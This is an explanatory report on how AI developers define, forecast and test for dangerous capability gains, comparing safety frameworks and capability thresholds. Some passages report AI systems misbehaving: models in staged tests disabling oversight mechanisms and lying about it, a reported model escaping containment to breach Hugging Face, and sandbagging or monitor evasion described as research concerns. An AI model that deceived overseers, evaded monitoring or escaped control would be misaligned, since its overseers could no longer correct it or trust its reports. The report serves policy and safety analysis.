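# Runaway Capabilities: How AI Developers and Researchers Define, Forecast and Detect Dangerous Capability Gains

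## What "runaway capabilities" means and where the idea came from

"Runaway capabilities" can be defined as gains in an artificial intelligence (AI) system's dangerous abilities that outpace its developer's capacity to foresee, detect or contain them. The phrase is a descriptive label rather than a standard legal or technical category, and AI developers seldom use it in their own safety documents. The systems at issue are frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of ability yet reached.

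The word "runaway" appears more often in argument than in engineering. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of how people argue about AI risk, groups 11 chains of reasoning from 10 speakers under the heading "Runaway technology outpaces human control". Some of these concern technical knowledge growing faster than human oversight, some concern systems that people can no longer steer, and some concern a sudden transition that nobody understands well. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, combines these concerns in a single sentence about self-improving systems whose abilities jump too quickly for people to understand or control.

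### Speed, surprise and loss of control

These complaints come apart, and it matters that they do, because a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Speed is the problem when an ability arrives before its safeguards, even if everyone saw the ability coming. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reported a complaint from two AI researchers, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, that companies run models in-house and that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Such a company may still know exactly what its model can do and be able to switch it off at any moment. The journalist Huo Jingnan (2026), in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, reported a broader worry among researchers who think the whole industry is racing while safety measures lag.

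Developers can be unaware of what a model can do without having lost control of it. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper of October 2023, reports that researchers and users frequently find abilities that testing before release had missed. For example, encouraging a model to work through a problem "step by step" makes it markedly better at mathematics and logic. Better arithmetic needs no special safeguard, but a plainer prompt would not have revealed this level of skill, and there is no obvious reason why a dangerous skill could not be hidden in the same way.

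Loss of control concerns whether people can still correct or stop a system, regardless of how capable it is or how well they understand it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, describes laboratory tests in which researchers gave models a goal to achieve "at all costs". The models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and, when questioned, produced false statements about having done so. Switching off a monitoring process is an ordinary computing task, so the episode required no large gain in ability. The researchers staged it and remained in charge throughout, so it illustrates the problem on a small scale but is not an actual loss of control.

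In practice, the problems tend to occur together. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Axios reported in *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). The incident involved both considerable hacking ability and a failure of containment. Still, a person can accept one of the three worries and reject another. Some experts think AI systems will never be able to escape human control, or that monitoring will catch them if they try, but they can still agree that safeguards arrive late and that tests are leaky.

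### How developers build and test a frontier model

Developers can be surprised by what a model can do because they do not program its abilities line by line. A model is a very large network of simple processing units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them, called weights. Developers choose the data, computing power and training method, but they have to find out what the network can do after it is trained.

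The process begins with pretraining, in which the network receives an enormous quantity of text, and often images and sound. For text, it learns to predict the next word. After each error, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The UK government's 2023 paper attributed most core abilities to this stage. Researchers can predict quite well how far the prediction error will fall as a developer adds data and computing power, but they are much worse at predicting which skills will come with the lower error.

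Post-training comes next and includes reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. Mathematics and computer code suit this method because software can check the answers. Developers have also trained models to write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, and these "reasoning" models do better when they have more computing power at the time of use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies post-training and computing power at the time of use as increasingly important to progress since January 2025. Anyone who tracks only the size of pretraining runs, which was sensible in 2023, will therefore miss much of what now drives progress.

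A model's capabilities can increase further without any change to its weights. Developers turn a model into an AI agent by adding software called scaffolding, which lets it make plans, browse the web, run code and keep notes. With the right tools, a model that could only describe how to search a network can carry out the search itself. The UK government noted that better prompts, tools and scaffolds need so little computing power that a wide range of people could use them to improve a model they already had access to.

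In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) propose that developers start testing before they train a new model, by examining weaker, earlier models for warning signs. Developers then test the new model at intervals during training and again before release, with outside researchers and auditors taking part. If the results are worrying, the developer should delay or pause the training run, change the method, or train a smaller model. Testing continues after release, partly because users find new ways to prompt a model and partly because developers keep updating it.

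A company can release a model in stages. It may let its own staff use the model, sell access through an online interface, or publish the weights for anyone to download. Other developers can then train a smaller model on the stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. Distillation alone cannot advance the frontier, but it can spread an ability to people who could never have afforded to create it.

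An evaluation therefore measures one set of weights with one set of tools and one computing budget, any of which can change a week later. A developer could test honestly and competently, find nothing alarming, and still have a dangerous system a few months later without training a new model from scratch.

### From Good's machine to tests for dangerous abilities

The fear that machines will overtake people is about as old as the computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing in 1951 saying that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described how this could happen in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed any person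 in every such activity could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *The Singularity*, Chalmers's philosophical analysis of the argument, spells out the implied repetition, with each generation of machines creating a more intelligent one.

Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, though readers often take the paper as a warning. Good thought the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition Scribner (2026) quotes in *What "RSI" means and why some fear it*. His argument is mostly about speed, with control as a proviso. He says little about surprise, since he thought the explosion would follow "unquestionably". That confidence is the weak point of his argument, because a machine's ability to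 design a better one does not guarantee that improvements will keep coming quickly. The later debate has largely been about whether they would.

Hanson, an economist, and Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued over this in a long series of blog posts in 2008. Yudkowsky later recast Good's idea in economic terms, as a question about the returns to "cognitive reinvestment", or how much further gain a system gets when it puts its gains in thinking ability back into improving itself. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which Brundage (2015) judged clearer and more rigorous than earlier writing on the subject, asked how long the "takeoff" from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI would last. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. The faster the takeoff, the less time there is to respond. Governments can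 pass laws and researchers can correct mistakes over decades, but in a takeoff lasting days, people would have to rely mostly on preparations they had already made.

All this was theory about machines that did not exist. By 2023 there were models to test, and Shevlane and colleagues, a group drawn from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes, put the problem on a different footing. Their case does not depend on an intelligence explosion. It starts from the observation that general-purpose models had tended to display new and hard-to-forecast abilities, including harmful ones that their developers did not intend. The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities:

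- cyber-offence
- deception
- persuasion and manipulation
- political strategy
- acquiring weapons
- long-horizon planning
- AI development
- situational awareness, such as distinguishing a test from real use
- self-proliferation, which includes breaking out of a local environment and running further copies

Building AI, the engine of Good's explosion, is now one item on a checklist.

Shevlane and colleagues also separate what a model can do from what it tends to do. They call for tests of both, but their rule of thumb is based mainly on ability: developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues the wrong ends. Extreme harm could be, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The rule is deliberately cautious and will flag some models that would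 never have hurt anyone, but testers can apply it without first determining what a model would do in situations nobody has yet seen.

The UK government's paper brought the same concern to heads of government in autumn 2023, as background for the first AI Safety Summit. It conceded that the abilities of frontier models "may be greater than we have been able to assess" and had appeared faster than expected. It also concluded that nobody could reliably predict which specific abilities a larger model would gain, though it noted that researchers dispute the most dramatic examples of sudden improvement. The paper set out to gather evidence for risk, and it acknowledged that some experts think some of the risks are overstated, so it is better read as a case for doing research than as a conclusion about how serious the risks are.

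### Where risk taxonomies put it

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) is probably the most thorough catalogue of AI risks. The current version, from researchers at MIT and elsewhere, draws 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorts them into 24 classes. None of the classes is called "runaway capabilities". The nearest is class 7.2, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", which covers systems that develop, access or receive abilities that increase their potential to cause mass harm. Its list of abilities is almost the same as the 2023 list from Shevlane and colleagues, but omits long-horizon planning. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risk, applies the class to corporate documents, including Amazon's statement that automated AI research could speed up the arrival of models with severe risks.

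Class 7.2 only partly matches the idea of runaway capabilities, because it covers the abilities an AI system has and not how they arise. The catalogue puts other parts of the idea in different classes: regulation that fails to keep pace with AI development is in 6.5 (governance failure), AI systems that act against human goals are in 7.1, and the use of AI to build cyberweapons is in 4.2. It has no separate class for unexpected capabilities. It also lists 62% of its risks as occurring after deployment and only 13% before, although a model may acquire a dangerous ability well before it is deployed.

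*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 272 specialists, who placed dangerous capabilities (class 7.2) among the five most severe risks. According to figures published by Axios, they estimated a 21.5% chance that this risk would lead to a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if companies and other organisations stay on their present course. Axios described this as a one-in-five chance of something that "could kill millions", which is too strong because the survey counted financial losses of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe. A very bad cyberattack could cause such losses without killing anyone.

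"Loss of control" is more established in law. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cite California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which both require developers to address it, but they found no agreed definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for systems operating outside anyone's control where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The European code does not require the loss to be irreversible. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is much broader and includes systems that operate beyond the scope their designers intended. The Hugging Face breach would plausibly meet the bill's definition but seems to fall well short of the international report's.

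Stix and colleagues plotted 12 scenarios from the literature by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to halt the harm). They distinguish three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but stays below the economic threshold that US agencies use for a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at enormous cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, which in their account means human extinction. They admit that the boundaries are rough, and they had to use economic damage as a proxy for both severity and persistence. They also excluded human disempowerment, so a future in which people survive but never regain authority over their own affairs has no clear place on the scale.

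A dangerous ability alone does not produce any of these degrees of loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three conditions for the severe cases: the system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity. A runaway gain mainly affects the first condition. People can also lose control without such a gain. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. A society that hands over one decision after another to AI systems could lose control over many years, even if people predicted and approved every step.

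## How developers turn the idea into capability thresholds

AI companies describe their plans for dangerous abilities in policies usually called safety frameworks. A framework sets out which abilities the company tests for, what level of each it considers dangerous, and what it will do when a model reaches that level. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write a framework, and four more later made the same promise. By the end of 2025, twelve developers had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

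Most of these policies are based on capability thresholds, which describe levels of ability at which the developer says it must strengthen its safeguards.

### One threshold taken apart

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) provides the clearest example, a biological one, because it spells out every step from the feared harm to the safeguard.

OpenAI starts with the harm and considers only "severe harm", meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One fear is that biological and chemical terrorism will become more likely and more frequent. The company then needs a threat model, which is a step-by-step account of how an ability could lead to the harm, covering who acts, what they use, what they target and what stands in their way. In this case, the actor is a novice with a basic technical background, the weapon is a known agent rather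 than a new one, and the obstacle is a lack of expertise.

A model becomes dangerous if it removes that obstacle. OpenAI therefore sets its "High" threshold at the point where a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with what they could do with the tools available in 2021. The usual word for this difference is uplift. A model that only repeats what a search engine would have found in 2021 provides no uplift, even if its answers look alarming.

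OpenAI cannot watch a novice build a weapon, so it relies on indirect tests. Automated tests check whether the model can supply sensitive information at five stages of making a biological weapon, from the initial idea to its release, and whether it can use relevant tools, such as those for ordering materials online. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, since a refusal reveals little about the model's capabilities. They decide in advance which scores would indicate that the model may have crossed the threshold. If the scores are inconclusive, OpenAI can add slower and more expensive "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or probing by human experts.

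The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which judges whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the planned safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Outside experts may supply tests and opinions but have no vote. For a model at this level, OpenAI requires strong protection against theft of the weights. It also requires safeguards against malicious users before release, which can include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring use, and restricting access.

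The whole chain depends on the threat model. If novices mainly lack laboratory skill rather than information, an AI model could do very well on the knowledge tests and still give them little practical help. It is worse if the AI model can help in a way the threat model leaves out, because developers would then have no test for it.

### If-then commitments, and noticing in time

Anthropic (2026) describes the principle behind its original policy as conditional, or "if-then", commitments. If a model exceeds a certain level of ability, then the company must introduce stricter safeguards. Nobody knows when a dangerous ability will arrive, but someone who expects it next year and someone who expects it in thirty years can agree on the same rule, because the company has to pay for the stricter safeguards only when the ability arrives.

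The rule fails if the developer doesn't notice in time that a model has crossed the threshold. Companies test at intervals, and good safeguards can take months to build, so a developer needs some warning before a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in scaling, so a model that passed its tests would still be below the threshold after considerable further growth. A year later, in a review on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and that it could not confidently predict buffers with its techniques. It had also finished one round of tests three days late. The 2024 version of the policy dropped the fixed buffer. It also allowed six months of post-training improvements between full assessments, up from three, because Anthropic had found that the shorter interval led to hurried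 tests.

There was a good reason for that change, but a longer interval is riskier when progress speeds up. Suppose a developer tests every six months, and a model that has just reached a warning level would need nine months, at the current pace, to reach the dangerous one. The next test will catch it with three months to spare. If the pace doubles, the model covers the same distance in four and a half months and crosses the threshold six weeks before anyone looks. (The numbers are invented, but any fixed schedule of tests has the same weakness.)

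Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers models from its DeepMind laboratory, deals with this problem more directly than the other frameworks. Google sets "alert thresholds" below its dangerous levels to flag a model that might reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. It also says it may test more often, or move the alert thresholds, if the rate of progress suggests that its safety buffer is too small. That is the right remedy, though it requires Google to notice that progress is speeding up, as well as what a model can already do.

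Even after testing a model, developers often cannot tell whether it has crossed a threshold. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Once its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests alone did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

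Developers have responded by acting whenever they cannot show that a model is below a threshold, rather than only when it has crossed one. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that a coming model called Astra might have reached the company's highest level for hacking ability. OpenAI had found only that it could not rule this out. This rule is safer for a company's own models, but Anthropic found it less useful for persuading others, because a company that is unsure whether its model is dangerous has a weak case for asking rivals and governments to act.

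### OpenAI's five criteria and two levels

Before it sets a threshold, a developer has to decide which dangers deserve one. OpenAI gives a risk full treatment, as a "Tracked Category", only if it meets five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the AI ability to a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a plausible threat model ends in harm on the scale defined above.
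- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

The three categories that qualify are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI includes self-improvement because it fears a rapid acceleration in AI abilities that would be hard to track and could have severe consequences that are hard to predict. This description is close to a definition of a runaway capability gain. Nuclear weapons did not qualify, partly because nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. OpenAI also dropped persuasion, which an earlier version covered, because it says the risks do not fit its definition of severe harm and often need society-wide remedies.

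Because a risk must be measurable to get a threshold, abilities for which nobody has a good test cannot get one, and these are the abilities most likely to take a developer by surprise. OpenAI partly makes up for this by studying a list of "Research Categories" without setting formal levels for them. The list includes a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, and "sandbagging", which is performing below its real ability in a test. OpenAI judged the threat models for self-copying too immature for full tracking. That may well be correct, but it leaves the company with no defined point at which it must act on that ability alone.

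OpenAI sets two levels for each category it tracks, High and Critical. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical when it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. The levels differ most in when safeguards must be in place. At High, OpenAI must protect the model from theft during development, but the full set of safeguards need only be ready before deployment. At Critical, OpenAI requires safeguards during development even if it never intends to release the model, because a model that can break into well-defended systems, or run AI research without people, could do damage from inside the company's own data centre.

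In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what Critical safeguards would be, so its framework said the company would halt further development of any model at that level until it had specified them. OpenAI expected to revise the framework before that situation arose. It had still not done so eleven days after the first warning about Astra, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a forthcoming revision. The paper also reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment, stricter isolation and monitoring for Astra, and a hold on the largest planned training run. Some training of Astra continued under the new controls. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, in its *Path to Astra* (2026), and released the model two days later.

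Outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI kept its promise. The company slowed down, at considerable sacrifice, and added safeguards during development. But it had promised to halt until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, and the 2025 framework contains no such standard to check the new controls against. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way in August, by which time the first model to need the rules already existed.

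### How the frameworks compare

METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks it examined in December 2025. Nine developers gave conditions for halting deployment, eight gave conditions for halting development, and seven committed to drawing out a model's full abilities in tests. METR recorded whether a policy contains each element, so a vague sentence can count as much as a detailed procedure. The table uses METR's descriptions to compare the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

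| Developer | Dangers covered | Names of levels | What a crossing triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Capability or usage thresholds, with no numbered levels for future models | Anthropic's own planned measures, beside stronger recommendations for the whole industry |
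| OpenAI (version 2, April 2025; revision announced August 2026) | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | High, Critical | High: full safeguards before deployment. Critical: safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
| Google (version 3.1, April 2026) | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment | Tracked Capability Levels, Critical Capability Levels | Tracked: a proportionate risk assessment. Critical: also a written safety case, which Google reviews before deployment |
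| Meta (as of December 2025) | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological | Moderate, high, critical | Critical: Meta stops development if it cannot mitigate the risk |
| Microsoft (as of December 2025) | CBRN; offensive cyber operations; advanced autonomy, including AI research | Low, medium, high, critical | Decisions on safeguards and deployment, with conditions for halting either deployment or development |
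| Amazon (as of December 2025) | CBRN; offensive cyber operations; automated AI research | Critical Capability Thresholds | Safeguards, with conditions for halting deployment but not development |
| xAI (as of December 2025) | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber; loss of control | Numerical thresholds on chosen metrics | Conditions for halting deployment but not development |

The developers agree most about biological weapons and hacking. They agree less about AI that automates AI research, for which Meta has no category. Anthropic's current policy, however, has no threshold for cyberattacks. The policy never made cyber operations a formal category. It only mentioned them as an ability under assessment, and version 3 removed that mention without explanation.

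Google added its Tracked Capability Levels in April 2026 to catch significant risks that appear below its Critical levels. One covers CBRN weapons. Another covers a model that can understand its own situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google can no longer rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google has no such early level for cyber.

Google and OpenAI also have different rules for using and developing models inside the company. Google requires deployment safeguards for a model with a dangerous level of hacking ability only before external release. For a model that can automate AI research, it also requires them for high-risk internal uses. Google can develop either model further without these safeguards, although it does require adequate security for the weights. OpenAI's Critical level is stricter about further development. If a gain arrives suddenly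 during training, a rule that takes effect at deployment will not cover what the model does before then.

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic has changed the if-then idea more than any other developer. Its earlier policy matched each level of capability with a set of protections, called an AI Safety Level. Anthropic described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models unless it could keep the risk acceptable, and readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary. Version 3, dated 24 February 2026, contains no such promise and separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

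The gap between Anthropic's recommendations for the industry and its plans for itself is widest for automated research. The current edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that a developer make a strong argument that nobody, including users backed by the most powerful states and the developer's own chief executive, could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, test its models' behaviour systematically and publish the findings. These steps are useful, but a company could take all of them and still be unable to make the strong argument.

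Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. The danger to the world depends on what every developer does, and if the careful ones stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act together, but ambiguous test results and an American political climate hostile to regulation prevented this. Some of the protections it had in mind for later levels may also be more than any single company can achieve. The research organisation RAND describes its highest standard for guarding model weights, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat their purpose.

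Anthropic has replaced the old promise with two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals, on which Anthropic grades itself. In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains why it has decided to go ahead. Outsiders must review a Risk Report if it covers a model past the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also demand an outside review of any Risk Report, though Anthropic may keep that review private.

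In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund think that losing the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They still view the new policy fairly favourably, because the old promise contained an escape clause, they doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer honesty about constraints to promises that a company will not keep. They also report that the old policy created a perverse incentive, since a threshold that triggers very expensive safeguards gives a company a reason not to declare that its model has reached it.

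That incentive is a reason to look at the timing. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its newest model did not cross the lower of its two thresholds for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to set out a case that it had dealt with the resulting risks. Two weeks later, in version 3 of its policy, Anthropic removed that threshold, kept only a more demanding one, and dropped the requirement. Anthropic had already begun to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, which cover some of the same ground, so the practical change was smaller than the change in the written policy. But if-then commitments are meant to make developers act when their models reach a threshold, and they cannot do that if developers remove the threshold as models approach it.

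### Clauses about what rivals do

Several developers reserve the right to adjust their safeguards in response to competitors. OpenAI may lower its requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another company has released a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable protections. It must announce the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's.

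Google's version is looser. When it assesses a model that people could misuse, it may consider whether similar models with weaker protections are already public, reasoning that one more adds little danger. For models that automate AI research, its list of factors for judging deployment safeguards does not include rivals' models. This makes some sense, because a rival's carelessness does not make a badly controlled system inside Google safer.

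Under its old policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Now, as Williams and Freund observe, it starts from a lower level of safeguards and promises to do more in certain conditions. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a model past the automated-research threshold, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument for safety. If all its competitors at that level can make such arguments, it will delay until it matches them. If one competitor finds a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a serious effort to catch up but will not necessarily delay development.

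Version 3 of Anthropic's policy does not commit the company to delay in a close race where some competitor is careless. Anthropic justifies this version by saying that such a race looks likely enough to prepare for. The policy leaves the company free to pause in that situation, and an April 2026 amendment makes this explicit, but outsiders cannot count on it to do so.

### Thresholds for ability and thresholds for risk

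A developer could instead set a risk threshold, which states the highest acceptable probability of a given harm. It might promise that releasing a model will not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. This is closer to what the public cares about than a capability threshold is. A powerful model with good safeguards can be less dangerous than a weaker model with none, but a threshold based only on capability would rank the powerful model as more dangerous.

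The probability is hard to estimate. Testers can give a model a hacking task and see whether it succeeds, but they have no comparable way to measure how often criminals would try the same thing, get past the safeguards and cause a disaster of a kind that has never happened. Capability thresholds are cruder, but testers can check them by observing what a model does.

The leading frameworks now combine capability thresholds with judgments about risk. When a model reaches a threshold, developers examine it more closely, then judge whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. None of the three biggest developers defines acceptable risk numerically. Google concedes that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. OpenAI gives figures for the size of the harm it is concerned about, but not for the probability it would tolerate.

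Developers can reasonably defend this looseness. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because the science of assessing these risks is young and models differ. Anthropic found that listing exact controls for future models was too rigid. It has also had to rewrite its automated-research threshold twice since February 2026, because readers and staff found cases that the wording left unclear. It says the threshold has been hard to pin down. A fixed benchmark score, which xAI favours, is easier for outsiders to check but can measure the wrong thing.

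Still, this flexibility mostly benefits the developer, which writes the threshold, runs the tests, interprets the results and may revise the wording afterwards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI describes types of safeguard without saying how sure it must be that they work, and concludes that the policy "isn't much of a commitment". A company could address this criticism without fixing every test in advance, by stating the level of confidence it requires or letting someone else judge whether it has reached that level.

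### What the law adds

Governments have begun to turn these voluntary policies into requirements. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to set measurable tiers of model capability for each systemic risk. Both leave the choice of thresholds largely to the developer, so the main change is that a company can now break the law by ignoring its own policy.

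In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet both sets of rules. The legal threshold for harm is far lower than the company's own. The new framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. The *Frontier Governance Framework* defines cyber offence as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by making them possible for less skilled people or by automating the search for software flaws. It defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This includes cases where a model evades its developer's controls or acts on its own in ways that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or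 theft if a person did them.

OpenAI divides each of these risks into three tiers. For loss of control, a first-tier model deceives only in narrow situations when heavily prompted. A second-tier model works at about the level of a human expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its written reasoning. A third-tier model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is escaping human control. OpenAI calls most of this scale exploratory. A developer would also struggle to apply the top tier, because a model that reached it could defeat the monitoring the developer would use to identify it.

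The European code also requires at least one tier for each risk to lie beyond what the model has reached, so that the developer has defined the next danger level before a model reaches it. The top cyber tier in OpenAI's May document has the same wording as OpenAI's Critical threshold, which Astra met in September. OpenAI would therefore have to define a fourth cyber tier to satisfy the code for Astra.

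## Thresholds for AI that automates AI research, and where AGI fits

Several AI companies say they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most or all cognitive work. Almost none of them uses AGI as a threshold. OpenAI's framework mentions AGI at the start as the company's mission but doesn't include it in any threshold. Instead, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google watch for AI that does the work of AI researchers.

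### Why AGI makes a poor trigger

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition leaves unclear whether manual work counts, in which case AGI would need robots, and whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages. OpenAI would also struggle to test a system against this definition before release, because nobody can be sure that it outperforms people at most paid work until employers have tried it.

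OpenAI once tied a promise to this definition in its charter. If a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it instead. OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but people could reasonably disagree about whether a rival had reached that point.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tried to make the idea more precise by replacing the single threshold with a grid. One axis separates narrow systems from general ones, which can handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The other grades performance. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better, a "competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "superhuman"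 system outperforms everyone. The paper placed ChatGPT at the emerging level of AGI. The grid lets people specify which kind of AGI they mean, but the paper doesn't supply a benchmark for measuring it, only a discussion of what a good one would need.

People described GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, in very different terms. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era" at the launch. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, read this as a claim about history, because OpenAI had not said that Astra had passed a measurement of AGI. Bauschard called Astra "Proto-AGI", partly because the public evidence did not show that it was better than people at most economically valuable work. The newsletter Latent Space reported that Jakub Pachocki, who leads OpenAI's research, called Astra an automated research intern. If a safety rule had applied to "AGI",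 OpenAI could have chosen whichever of these descriptions was convenient.

The coding company Magic is an exception, at least in name, because it called its 2024 safety framework the *AGI Readiness Policy*. But the policy's threshold was a score of 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems. If a model exceeded this score, Magic promised to add a full system of tests for dangerous capabilities before developing the model much further.

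Automated research is also more closely connected to the danger than AGI is. When Anthropic added a research threshold in October 2024, it said this ability could bring rapid and unpredictable advances that might outpace its evaluations. In its current policy, Anthropic adds that faster AI research alone could make all the other dangers it tracks, including biological weapons, develop very quickly.

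A model could reach either milestone without the other. One that was excellent at programming and experiments but poor at law or teaching might transform AI research while falling short of AGI. A system as good as the median skilled adult at nearly everything would count as competent AGI on DeepMind's grid, but it might not be able to advance frontier AI, since the median skilled adult does not do so.

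A developer can at least measure research speed in principle, since it knows when it finished each model and how well each one scored. The table gives slightly shortened versions of the thresholds, with Google's based on its February 2025 wording.

| Developer | Level | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, since April 2025 | High | Have the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
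| OpenAI, since April 2025 | Critical | Be a superhuman research-scientist agent, or cause a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustainably for several months |
| Anthropic, March 2025 to February 2026 | Lower level, "AI R&D-4" | Fully automate entry-level AI research work |
| Anthropic, March 2025 to February 2026 | Upper level | Cause a dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling |
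| Anthropic, since July 2026 | Automated R&D | Be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress |
| Google, February 2025 | Uplift level 1 | Accelerate AI development so that progress is substantially faster than its historical rate |
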